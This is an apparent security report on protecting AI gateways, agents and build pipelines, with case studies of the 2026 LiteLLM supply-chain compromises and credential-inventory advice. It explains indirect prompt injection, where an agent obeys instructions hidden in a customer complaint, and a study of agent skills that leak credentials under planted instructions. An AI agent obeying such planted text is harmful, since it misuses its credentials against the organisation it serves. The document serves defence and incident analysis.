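# Securing the credentials, pipelines, networks and data of AI deployments

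## What an AI deployment is made of and what its credentials open

An AI deployment is the set of connected programs and services through which an organisation uses an AI model. It includes the application that people see and the model itself, which runs either on the organisation's own machines or at an outside provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It also includes ordinary software, such as databases, caches, logs, and the automated tools that build and install new versions. Most of the traffic between these parts happens with no person present, so the software proves its identity to other systems with a machine credential, which is a key, token or certificate. Many sources call the account behind the credential a "non-human identity".

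The attack surface of a deployment is every point where an outsider can get in or supply input. Some of those points are flaws in code. Others are credentials left where outsiders can find them, and a stolen credential gives entry even when the code has no flaws.

### Scope and reach

Most keys that model providers issue are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A provider that receives a valid key cannot tell from the key alone whether its customer or a thief sent it.

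A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it allows, which an administrator can usually read on a settings page. Its reach is everything an attacker can get to from it, directly or through further credentials found on the way. Reach can be much larger than scope, and no settings page shows it. In October 2026, an attacker used a leaked key to an internal agent platform at LiteLLM, the company behind a widely used AI gateway. The platform stored an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account, so the key's reach included every code repository, the secrets in the build system and the public release itself (Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*).

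A platform can give a running program a workload identity, which the program exchanges for short-lived tokens instead of storing a key. Applications hosted on the cloud platform Vercel sign in to its AI gateway this way, using an automatically issued OpenID Connect token, so their code contains no provider keys. Such a token is normally still a bearer token, so a thief can use it, but only until it expires.

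### The parts and what they hold

A user's request goes to a model, and the response comes back. A code change goes from a developer to production through a pipeline, the automated steps that build, test, publish and deploy software. The table lists the usual parts in order, first along the request's path and then along the code change's path.

| Part | What it does | Credentials it typically holds | Data that stays there |
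|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Takes the user's question | A key to the gateway | Conversations, application logs |
| AI gateway | Passes requests to several model providers | Keys for all of those providers, an administrator key, a database password | Cached answers, usage records |
| Model server or outside provider | Runs the model | Its own service accounts | Prompts and answers, for as long as the retention terms allow |
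| Agent platform | Runs AI agents | The tokens the agents act with | Agent memory, history of actions |
| Tools and MCP servers | Offer data or actions to an agent, in the case of MCP servers through the Model Context Protocol | Passwords and keys for the systems behind them | Query logs, changes made in other systems |
| Database and logs | Keep the gateway's state | Encrypted provider keys | Prompts and answers, often readable |
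| Code repository | Stores source code and its history | Developers' tokens, deployment keys | Old versions, including secrets that someone later deleted |
| Runner | Carries out the pipeline's steps | The pipeline's secrets, while it works | Build logs, build caches |
| Package or container registry | Distributes finished software | Publishing tokens | Every released version |
| Production cluster | Runs the result | Copies of secrets from the central store | Configuration, running state |

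### Following a user's request

Suppose a caseworker asks an internal assistant to summarise a customer's complaint and open a ticket about it. The design in the UK Ministry of Justice's *AI Gateway* documentation is a reasonable example of the path such a request takes. A load balancer receives the request and ends the encrypted connection. A web firewall then checks the request against lists of permitted senders before it reaches LiteLLM, which runs on a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines, managed together, that runs packaged programs). Administrators use a separate hostname and sign in through Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID.

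The application identifies itself to the gateway with a "virtual key", a bearer token that the gateway issues. According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the gateway looks the key up in a cache, or in the database if the cache lacks it, and checks that the key has budget left. It then applies limits for the whole server, the key, the user and the team. A router picks a copy of the requested model, tries another copy in the same group if that one fails, and then moves to any fallback group the operator has configured. LiteLLM can translate requests for more than 100 providers. If the fallbacks cross providers, a prompt can reach a company that the application's developer did not anticipate.

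The virtual key stops at the gateway, which calls the provider with the provider's own key. Envoy AI Gateway, also open source, works the same way. Applications hold one internal token, and the gateway attaches the right provider key to each request. It stores long-lived provider keys as Kubernetes secrets.

Because of this swap, someone who steals a virtual key still has to go through the gateway, with its budgets and limits, while someone who steals the provider key can bypass them by calling the provider directly. The gateway's administrator credential, which LiteLLM calls the master key, is also more dangerous than a virtual key because it can create other keys, as LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* page explains.

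The text of the complaint now leaves the organisation's network if an outside provider runs the model. Self-hosting keeps the model call inside the network, but other parts of the system may still send the text out. For example, an operator of Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, a commercial gateway, can add a filter, called a guardrail, that screens prompts and answers. The gateway then sends both to Amazon for evaluation, even when the model runs in-house.

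After the gateway returns the answer to the user, it writes its records. LiteLLM's *What is stored in the DB* lists virtual keys, model settings and a log of all API requests among the contents of the database, along with an audit log of configuration changes that is off by default without an enterprise licence. LiteLLM states in its security FAQ that it encrypts provider keys in the database but keeps request logs, cached prompts and cached answers in plain text. The Ministry of Justice has turned response caching off. If the operator never set a separate encryption key, LiteLLM derives one from the master key. In that case, a thief with the master key and a copy of the database can decrypt every provider key in it.

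The caseworker also wanted a ticket. Opening one takes an agent, because a model alone only produces text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model combined with memory, tools and an outside environment. Some tools retrieve information and others change things. Here the agent might call one tool to fetch the customer's record and another to create the ticket, each with its own stored credential. The record then goes to the model through the gateway as part of the next prompt. The gateway's logs may keep a copy, which the customer database's access rules don't protect.

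### Following a code change

A developer signs in to the code repository with a personal token and proposes a change. The repository starts the pipeline, and a runner fetches the code and tests it. In machine learning this step also covers models, and Patel, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Secure MLOps*, define continuous integration as the automated testing and validation of both new code and model updates. The runner may need a publishing token for the package registry, a cloud credential for the deployment, and perhaps a model provider's key for the tests. Anyone who can change the pipeline's instructions can usually make the runner use those secrets for something else, so a person allowed to edit a build file may also be able to publish software.

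The runner then sends the finished package or container image to a registry, and a deployment tool installs it in production. In the Ministry of Justice's design, Terraform creates the cloud resources and generates the database credentials, while a program called External Secrets Operator copies connection details from Amazon's secret store into the cluster. Each copied secret therefore exists in at least two places, and an inventory of only the central store will miss the copy in the cluster.

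At this point the path of the code change joins that of the user's request. The new software runs inside or beside the gateway and can read any provider keys and database passwords the gateway process holds. A bad package in the pipeline can therefore expose the keys, and an attacker with a stolen repository token can introduce such a package. In an older example from Patel and colleagues, researchers at the security firm SpiderSilk showed that a single misconfiguration had exposed credentials for the private code repositories of Clearview AI, the facial recognition company.

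### What AI adds

A gateway keeps an organisation's provider keys in one place, so developers no longer store and replace them in every application. This helps because the organisation can replace one guarded key faster than thirty scattered copies. Unit 42, the threat research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells a gateway, recommends using one for this sort of reason. But a gateway has to accept traffic from every application while holding every provider's keys, so one break-in exposes all of the accounts. If the organisation guards the gateway no better than it guarded the scattered keys, the worst possible breach is probably more damaging than before.

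Conventional software follows steps that its programmers wrote, but an agent can choose its steps based on the text it reads, and strangers may have written some of that text. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, such as the customer's complaint. If the agent takes those instructions as part of its task, it calls a tool with its own valid credential, so the attacker never needs to see the credential. Narrowing the credential's scope limits what such an attack can do, but storing it more safely doesn't help.

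Kim and colleagues describe agents along seven design dimensions. The two that bear most directly on credentials are the trustworthiness of an agent's inputs and the sensitivity of the data it can reach. The dangerous design combines arbitrary input with broad access, which also makes an agent useful for a wide range of work. An agent that reads arbitrary web pages but holds no credentials can expose little, and outsiders have few ways to attack an agent with broad access if it reads only fixed internal material.

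A stolen provider key is also easy to sell. Security researchers call running models on a victim's account "LLMjacking", and a trade has grown around it. Unit 42 describes "transfer stations", resale services that advertise on marketplaces such as Taobao. Their software hides where requests come from, rotates through a pool of real credentials and bills the customers. Some customers are developers who want cheap access or live where the provider does not sell it. The operators need keys that cost them less than the retail price, so many use stolen ones.

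The best current figure for the cost of LLMjacking comes from incidents handled by Google's Mandiant division and described in Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes its central finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in individual incidents and reached $1m in total at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Unit 42 reports nearly $1m in charges from its own cases. Both companies sell security services, and both numbers come from the worse end of what their responders saw, so $1m is a loss to plan for, not an average. Google's own summary puts victims' bills at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

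*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) draws on the same Google report to describe a reseller that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while a victim paid almost $1m for the computing. The reseller would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at that price to match the victim's loss, so a business paying for its own computing could not sustain it. In another case, thieves made over 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours. According to Unit 42, such theft goes unnoticed because many providers set no limit on use and add up the charges at the end of a billing cycle.

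Organisations that don't use AI can also be victims. In several of Google's incidents, attackers used ordinary cloud credentials to switch on model services that the organisation had never activated. Thieves can test stolen credentials for model access within seconds. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes planting fake Amazon cloud credentials on decoy servers. Over six days, one operator took 53 of them and tried them on Bedrock, Amazon's model service, within ten seconds of each theft. The operator's script also looked for the settings files of AI coding tools and for credentials in a runner's home folder. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that, after LiteLLM's malicious release in October 2026, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials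 for model access within about four and a half hours of the upload. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found a resale operation that scanned the internet for model endpoints that require no credentials, and that also targeted MCP servers.

### What is not new

The Ministry of Justice lists eight main components for its gateway. Two are separate LiteLLM deployments, one for users and one for administrators. The other six are a database, a shared cache, a load balancer, a firewall, staff sign-in and a secret store, all of which would be found in any web service of similar size. These six fail in the usual ways, through an open port, a password in a repository, or an account with far more rights than its job requires. Intruders are not always after the AI, either. Fadilpašić reported in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (July 2026) that attackers had used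 hijacked gateways to mine cryptocurrency, as attackers have long done with compromised cloud accounts.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) likewise concludes, from a survey of IT and security professionals, that AI magnifies existing problems with machine accounts rather than creating a new kind of identity. Fewer than a quarter of the organisations had documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities, and more than 16% did not track the creation of new ones. A company that sells software for managing machine identities sponsored the survey, so the percentages deserve some caution. The conclusion is less suspect, because the sponsor would have gained at least as much from a finding that the problem was new.

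Kim and colleagues, by contrast, call the security challenges of agents "fundamentally different from those in traditional software systems". The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The Cloud Security Alliance looks at how organisations create, own and retire credentials, and in those respects an agent's token is like any other service account's. Kim and colleagues look at what makes a program use its credential, and agents are new in that a stranger's text can do this. The damage the stranger can then do still depends on the token's scope, and administrators were making mistakes in setting scopes long before there were agents.

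## How one unrevoked key led to a malicious LiteLLM release

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a version of the gateway that contained code to steal credentials. The attacker got in using a key that the company had accidentally published in May and never revoked, without needing a flaw in LiteLLM's software. LiteLLM gave several partly mistaken explanations while it was still investigating. It now treats the analysis that Wang and the company's security director published on 23 October as authoritative.

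### From a configuration file to the owner's account

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public code repository. The file contained the master key to the company's deployment of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool whose agents wrote and proposed code changes to GitHub repositories. Staff quickly noticed and overwrote the commit, which removed it from the repository's visible history. They also identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

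Overwriting the commit gave little protection. Anyone who had already copied the file still held a working key, and GitHub can keep an overwritten commit available to people who know its identifier. Five months later, the company's own analysis linked to the file by that identifier. The company had rightly decided to revoke the keys, which should have ended the matter, but it did not revoke one of them. A test call with the old key on any of the next 136 days would have revealed the omission.

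An outside audit did not catch it either. LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report on 8 September, when the exposed key had been valid for more than three months. For such a report, an independent firm checks whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. Auditors test samples, so they can easily miss one forgotten key.

On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the agent platform and took the GitHub token stored there. The platform's agents needed a token to open pull requests, which are proposals to change code. A service account that could do only that, in a few chosen repositories, would have been enough, and a thief with its token could have read some code and filed unwanted proposals. LiteLLM had instead given the platform the GitHub organisation owner's token from the GitHub command-line tool, without narrowing its scope, so the attacker could control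 every repository.

Two-factor authentication did not help because it protected the owner's login but not the command-line token that GitHub issued afterwards. GitHub normally makes an owner confirm their identity again before a sensitive change, but Wang explains that command-line tokens are exempt from this check.

### From the owner's account to a signed release

The attacker next went after the build system's secrets by adding commits to branches of internal repositories. The commits contained pipeline instructions that made the runners send out whatever secrets they held. Code review, the usual control against malicious changes, normally applies when someone merges a branch into the main code, but the runners carried out these instructions on the branches before any merge.

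The stolen secrets included command-line tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. LiteLLM had thus repeated the agent platform's mistake by giving its pipelines the engineers' personal tokens instead of a limited service account. The attacker also got into several other internal systems and searched them for more credentials, mainly keys to model providers.

LiteLLM publishes from a separate release repository, and the attacker tried to change it so that it would fetch the package from a malicious repository. The release repository used branch protection, a GitHub setting that requires approval before code enters a branch. Its rules on who could approve a change were strict, and the attacker could not get approval. The attacker then used the owner's token, which had permission to change these rules, to bypass them and switch them off, and pushed the change through.

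Publishing the altered repository required one more approval. Normally an authorised engineer starts a release and a special account approves it. That account works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office, which a remote attacker cannot copy. Earlier that week, however, the company had relaxed the rule to get releases and bug fixes out faster, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. This gave no protection against one person holding two engineers' tokens, and the attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

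The relaxed rule does not explain the whole attack. Wang points out that if the rule had stayed strict, the owner's token would still have let the attacker relax or remove it. The company believes the attacker used the engineers' tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log. A strict rule would therefore have forced one more visible change, and perhaps won some time if someone was watching the log. But the attacker had already made a conspicuous change by switching off the release repository's protections, and LiteLLM still learned of the attack only after the release was public.

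According to the later analysis, the owner's account could override both the merge restrictions and the release approval, and a token for that account was stored in an experimental tool. This makes it hard to defend the word "independent" in LiteLLM's statement, on the day of the attack, that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls".

### Publication, discovery and removal

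The malicious version, 1.107.0, went to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It also went to the registries that hold ready-to-run Docker images of the LiteLLM gateway.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | The package appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The Docker images become available |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release |
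| 13:23 | PyPI stops serving the package |
| 13:41 | Outside researchers at the security company Socket publish an alert |
| 14:20 | The last malicious Docker image is gone |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen Amazon credentials |
| 20:30 | LiteLLM publishes its first explanation of the attack |

The company learned of the package about three quarters of the way through the package's time on PyPI. Removing the Docker images took almost another hour because colleagues had to wake the people with registry access. The images were still available when Socket published *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026).

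Anyone who installed LiteLLM from PyPI in those 104 minutes without specifying an exact version received the malicious package. A post on the Korean PyTorch community's forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), lists the affected Docker tags, the labels users request images by. They included "latest" and "main-stable". Some operators choose tags like "main-stable" to avoid surprises. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were not affected.

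The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the security company SafeDep, the malware collected SSH keys, credentials for the three big cloud platforms, pipeline secrets, browser passwords, tokens of AI coding tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database. On cloud machines it also requested the credentials of the machine's own role from the platform, so an organisation that stored no cloud keys and relied on workload identity could still lose a short-lived token. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the malware also installed a backdoor, so replacing the stolen keys was not enough to make an infected machine safe.

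Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to Martin. That is roughly 470 a minute if all came from PyPI. One busy pipeline can install the same package hundreds of times, and some downloads only feed mirrors, so Martin's "tens of thousands of users" probably overstates the number of separate organisations. But a single download onto a gateway could expose the accounts of everyone who used that gateway. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

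According to Wiz, attackers first tested stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the upload. That was less than two hours after the last Docker image was gone. A team that replaced its keys as soon as it read the news the next morning was probably too late to prevent the first attempts to use them.

To contain the attack, LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure the attacker had not touched. It then assumed that the attacker had all the company's credentials and began revoking them, including those for outside vendors.

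That assumption mattered because the first explanation of the attack was wrong. For about two days LiteLLM believed that the attacker had found developers' GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal gateway exposed to the internet, and the Korean forum post reports this as the company's belief. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026), written before the company had identified the master key as the source, also traces the malicious packages to compromised GitHub tokens. A responder who trusted the early explanation might have replaced the GitHub tokens and cleaned up the logs but left the master key active.

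### The March attack through Trivy

This was the second time in 2026 that someone had published malicious versions of LiteLLM. The earlier attack began with Trivy, a widely used program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP redirected Trivy's release tags to a malicious version, according to HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

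LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check without pinning it to a known version, so it automatically picked up the malicious one. The malware then stole a PyPI publishing token held on the same runner. Pinning Trivy would have kept the malicious version out. The scanner did not need to publish anything, so LiteLLM could have kept the token away from it, which would have protected the token even if the malicious version had got in. The security company Trend Micro concludes that security tools in a pipeline have the same access as deployment tools.

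On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The first ran its malicious code when the gateway started. The second added a file that ran with any Python program, as the October malware did. An official advisory, reproduced by the security mailing list host Openwall (2026), confirms that a token was exposed through Trivy before the two malicious uploads. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* notes that neither version had a matching release tag on GitHub or had passed through the project's normal pipeline. A user who compared PyPI with GitHub could have noticed the mismatch.

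PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). People who ran the official Docker image were not affected, because LiteLLM built it from pinned packages that did not include the malicious versions. In October, pinning did not protect these users, because the pipeline itself produced malicious images.

Even a short exposure could do a great deal of harm, because LiteLLM was present in 36% of the cloud environments in Wiz's data (*Three's a Crowd*, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes an archive of stolen files later found by the security company Hudson Rock. The archive held 433,909 files, of which 118,829 were copies of data from runners, tied to 2,488 business domains. The article also cites an estimate by another company, CloudSEK, that the theft may have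 exposed 434,000 pipelines. That number is suspiciously close to the total number of files, so Hudson Rock's count of runner copies is a safer guide to the scale. A third estimate puts the stolen material at 195 terabytes, over a thousand times the size of the 153-gigabyte archive.

*AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) reports that in March, Wiz saw attackers checking the stolen credentials within as little as 24 hours. The October figure of four and a half hours is much shorter, but two incidents are too few to establish a trend. Australian police have since charged two men who they allege belong to TeamPCP. Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker.

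### Why the hardening after March did not prevent October

After the March attack, LiteLLM paused releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials, brought in Google's Mandiant to investigate, and checked every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 against its source code. It also hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway and started paying outside researchers for reports of flaws, including supply-chain flaws. On 30 March it announced a rebuilt pipeline, which it calls "CI/CD v2".

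On 30 October the company published *What we are changing after October 21*, a post about why this work had not prevented the second attack. Most of the reasons are clear from comparing the March changes with the attack Wang describes.

| Change after March | What it guards against | What the attacker did in October |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts packages from a recognised pipeline and needs no stored token | Uploads with a stolen publishing token | Made the recognised pipeline publish the package |
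| Scans and tests in isolated environments | A malicious scanner reading release credentials | Entered through the agent platform, with no malicious scanner |
| Separate repositories for testing and release | A break-in at one repository spreading to the other | Used an owner's token that covered both |
| Docker release tags that nobody can change | Someone replacing an existing release | Published a new release, to which movable tags such as "latest" then pointed |
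| Signed Docker images | Someone passing off an image built elsewhere | Had the real pipeline build and sign the release |

Each change was a sensible response to the March attack, in which someone stole a publishing token and bypassed the pipeline. The new protections made it harder to take release credentials out of the build system, but the owner of the GitHub organisation, or any tool that held the owner's token, could still change what the build system did. The October attacker used the pipeline itself, with an administrator's rights. LiteLLM opened an early version of its agent platform to the public on 8 May, more than five weeks after announcing the new pipeline, so a review of release security in March could easily have missed the platform.

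The company had also not finished applying its own principles. One of the four in LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* was to reduce the number of sensitive values available to its pipelines, but in October the attacker still found two engineers' personal tokens in those pipelines.

The hardening helped somewhat. In March the attackers had a token that worked from anywhere until someone revoked it. In October there was no stored PyPI token to steal, so cutting off the attacker's access to GitHub probably also ended their ability to publish to PyPI. The restricted approvals on the release repository also forced the attacker to override them openly. If that override had set off an alarm and someone had been awake to respond, LiteLLM might have stopped the release before it reached PyPI.

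Since October the company has replaced its image-signing key, and on 15 November LiteLLM reported that it had moved to "keyless" signing, which leaves no stored key for a thief to copy and use elsewhere. But this would not have stopped the October release, because the attacker got the real pipeline to do the signing.

Two other measures address flaws in the gateway's code. Since 12 November, LiteLLM has used its private registry to give customers fixes for the most severe flaws before publishing them. The security firm Trail of Bits has also reviewed the code in a programme it runs with OpenAI, and LiteLLM is now releasing the resulting fixes. Both measures should make the gateway harder to break into, but a code review would not have found the key from May, because the key was valid and worked as designed.

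## Listing the credentials and tracing what each can reach

LiteLLM's leaked master key led to the owner's GitHub account, but no one could have known this from the key alone. To find such a path, someone has to list the credentials a deployment uses, record where each one is stored, and follow the connections from one system to the next.

### Where to look

An inventory needs both lists from the systems that issue credentials and searches for copies. Cloud accounts, model providers, GitHub, the gateway and other issuers can usually list the credentials they have issued, but they can't show where people have put copies. Searching files and messages finds copies, but only in the places searched. Comparing the results exposes gaps. If an issuer lists a key that no search has found, there may be a copy in a place nobody has searched. A key found in a search but missing from every issuer's list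 may belong to a supplier or to someone's personal account.

Cloud accounts are the easiest place to start because the provider keeps a list of credentials, which may include keys that nobody deliberately created. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which draws on data from thousands of the monitoring company's customers, found that Azure generates long-lived keys for each new AI resource by default and that 97% of Azure organisations leave this setting unchanged. Nearly half of the organisations using Google's Gemini had long-lived Gemini keys. Old keys also accumulate, and about 30% of Amazon user accounts with active keys had one more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023.

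A search of a code repository needs to cover the full history of every branch, because deleting a secret from the current version leaves it in earlier ones. The usual measure of the problem is GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian, which sells software for finding secrets, scans public GitHub commits for known key formats and uses machine learning to recognise passwords and other secrets without a fixed format. It found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Public commits grew by 43%, so the rate per commit fell slightly, and the growing volume of code explains the increase better than growing carelessness does. Commits co-written by Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the average rate in 2025, but by December their rate matched that of human-written commits.

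Secrets for AI services rose faster, by 81% to 1,275,105. Some of that rise may reflect better detection, since GitGuardian added many AI-specific detectors during the year. Newly popular services also contributed, such as DeepSeek, with 113,000 new keys. Private repositories need the same search as public ones, because GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of the public ones.

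The settings page that lists a pipeline's stored secrets is an incomplete inventory, because runners and developers' laptops also hold credentials in files, caches and build output. Malware called Shai-Hulud 2, which spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, collected secrets from the machines that installed it. In the data from 6,943 machines, 59% of them runners, GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, on average, so deleting a key from one settings file probably leaves several copies behind.

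Access logs can reveal pipeline keys that a search has missed. Datadog searched cloud providers' logs for successful calls that used a long-lived key and came from the IP addresses of GitHub's runners. It found that 46% of the organisations that deploy to Amazon's cloud from GitHub still used stored keys for at least some of the work. Any organisation can run the same check on its own logs, but the check will miss keys that nobody used in the period the logs cover and keys used only from runners on its own machines.

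### Agents, MCP servers and chat

Agents add credential locations that older checklists leave out. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that most MCP servers receive their credentials through command-line arguments or environment variables, often from a configuration file kept by the AI application. People then publish these files along with their code. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked at the time. Keys end up in these files partly because several popular setup guides show them typed in directly.

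Astrix, a company that sells security for machine identities, produced another much-quoted set of figures by studying 5,205 MCP server projects. According to its report, *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), 88% of servers need credentials, 53% rely on static keys or tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant a program limited access without handing over a password. These figures are rough because a language model classified each project from its README file, the introduction written for users, without examining the code. About 30% of the projects turned out not to be real servers, so the percentages probably describe fewer than 4,000. The model couldn't identify the credential type for another 26%, and Skverer doubts the 88% in particular. The study is decent evidence that installation instructions often ask for a static key, but it can't show what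 any organisation has actually installed.

Agent skills are harder to check. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability, and it often runs on the user's own machine with access to every credential the agent can read. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a random tenth of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace. The researchers used keywords and code analysis to pick out 3,156 suspicious skills, then ran these in a sandbox stocked with fake credentials, each with a unique marker so that they could trace it. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with a malicious instruction planted in the material it processed. After a manual review, the researchers concluded that 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. They judged 437 of these careless and 83 malicious.

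Of the 1,371 careless faults, 1,007 were leftover debugging lines that print a token or other sensitive value. Agent frameworks pass a script's printed output to the model, so a printed token becomes part of the conversation and may end up in the agent's memory or the gateway's logs. An inventory should therefore cover conversation histories as well as files.

Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal use, but in their own tests they classified 237 skills as leaking in at most one of the three ordinary runs and vulnerable mainly to planted instructions. The overall rate of 3.1% could still be too low, because the researchers dropped skills with no matching keywords and could analyse only Python and JavaScript code. They also found that after developers removed hardcoded credentials from 107 repositories, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent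 copies.

People paste keys into chat and ticketing tools when they are fixing something urgent. Of the internal leaks GitGuardian recorded in 2025, 68% were only in code, 28% only in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, and 4% in both. A team that scans only its code will therefore miss more than a quarter of the leaks. *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* (Cabra, 2025) puts the share outside code at 43%, using data from the security company Entro, but that figure also includes pipeline logs.

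An organization can't search for copies of its credentials held by another company. Okta's *Threat Research* describes how administrators connect plugins to Microsoft's Security Copilot. For three in four plugins, they can create a long-lived token in the system they want to connect and upload it to Microsoft's servers. The customer then has to find the token in the issuing system's list.

### What to record

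The inventory should identify each credential without containing it, because a spreadsheet of working keys would be the best thing an intruder could find.

| Field | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The issuer's reference number, or the last few characters | Lets people match copies without handling the secret |
| Owner | A team and a named person who can approve a replacement | Without one, nobody dares to switch the key off |
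| Scope | The permissions shown by the issuer | People tend to remember what a key is for, which may be much less than it allows |
| Lifetime | Creation and expiry dates | Shows which keys will work until someone revokes them |
| Last use | Date, source address and calling program | Helps to find unused keys and unexpected users |
| Storage | Every known copy, including those at suppliers | Shows which systems give access to the credential |

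The owner field should name a team rather than a person, because a key can outlast an employee's time in the job. Cabra found that 7.5% of machine identities in Entro's cloud data were five to ten years old, and compared this with a median job tenure of 3.9 years.

The "last use" field can mislead about whether a key is still needed. A key that looks abandoned may be required by a job that runs once a year, and a recently used key may have no legitimate users left if the recent use came from an attacker.

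### Testing whether a key still works

Searches turn up many keys that no longer work, but leaked keys often keep working for years, so an old key shouldn't be assumed dead. If outsiders may have seen a key, the owner should revoke it first and test it only to confirm that the issuer now rejects it. A careful test of any other key goes roughly as follows.

1. Confirm that the key belongs to the organisation, or get the owner's permission. Trying a stranger's key may be illegal even when the motive is good.
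2. Look the key up in the issuer's list, which may settle the question without a test.
3. Copy the "last use" entry into the inventory, because the test may overwrite it.
4. Tell whoever monitors the system. The key may be a decoy that sets off an alarm.
5. Make one call, to the issuer's official address, that returns as little as possible. Amazon's cloud and GitHub both offer calls that identify the account behind a credential. With a model provider, asking for the list of available models runs no model and costs nothing.
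6. Record the result and stop. Opening customer records to see what the key can do would itself be a data breach.

The tester should never paste the key into a website that offers to check it, or try it on one server after another until one accepts it. Either action reveals the key to strangers. Passwords need extra care because failed login attempts can lock an account that a live service depends on.

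Some secrets can be checked without logging in anywhere. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with public logs of website certificates. They matched 4.5% of the keys to trusted certificates, and 2,600 of those certificates were still valid in September 2025.

A successful call proves that a key works, but a refusal doesn't prove that it's dead, because the issuer may accept the key only from certain addresses or the account may have run out of credit. Many secrets can't be tested safely. GitGuardian counts 1.3 million secrets on its business platform that it can't check, and rates about 17,000 of them critical. By its risk scores, a team that dealt only with confirmed keys would overlook 46% of the critical secrets. Untested keys should stay on the list, marked "unknown".

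### Why published ratios are a poor check

A team that has found 3,000 machine credentials may want to estimate whether that is most of them, but the ratios of machine to human identities that vendors publish vary widely. The usual figures, about 80 to 144 machine identities per human, come from sources including Vanson Bourne's *2025 Identity Security Landscape* (2025), a survey for the security company CyberArk; Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026); and Entro's customer data. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) and the identity security company Veza give much lower ratios.

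| Source | Machine identities per human | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Veza | 17 | Non-human identities, such as service accounts, per human worker |
| Sysdig | 45, or 35 without outliers | Service accounts and users in cloud accounts |
| Vanson Bourne | 82 | Survey of 2,600 IT security decision-makers |
| Palo Alto Networks | 109 | Survey of 2,930 security decision-makers |
| Cabra | 144 | 27 million identities in Entro's customer data |

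Much of the spread in machine identities per person comes from what each source counts. Palo Alto Networks includes secrets, certificates and tokens, so one program with three credentials could count several times. Sysdig counts only service accounts. Of the 109 machine identities per person that Palo Alto Networks reports, 79 are AI agents, leaving 30 others. Vanson Bourne had reported 82 a year earlier. Unless at least 52 of those were agents, the number of other machine identities per person fell over the year, which is hard to believe. Respondents probably counted differently, or guessed.

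People are also hard to count. Sysdig found that one employee who uses six Microsoft applications can appear as seven users in Azure. Nearly 15% of the organisations in its data had no cloud user accounts at all, because their staff sign in through an outside service. A few extreme cases also distort the averages, including an organisation with more than 1.6 million unassigned service accounts. Some of the difference also comes from when the counts were made. Entro's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) gives a ratio of 92 to one for the previous year.

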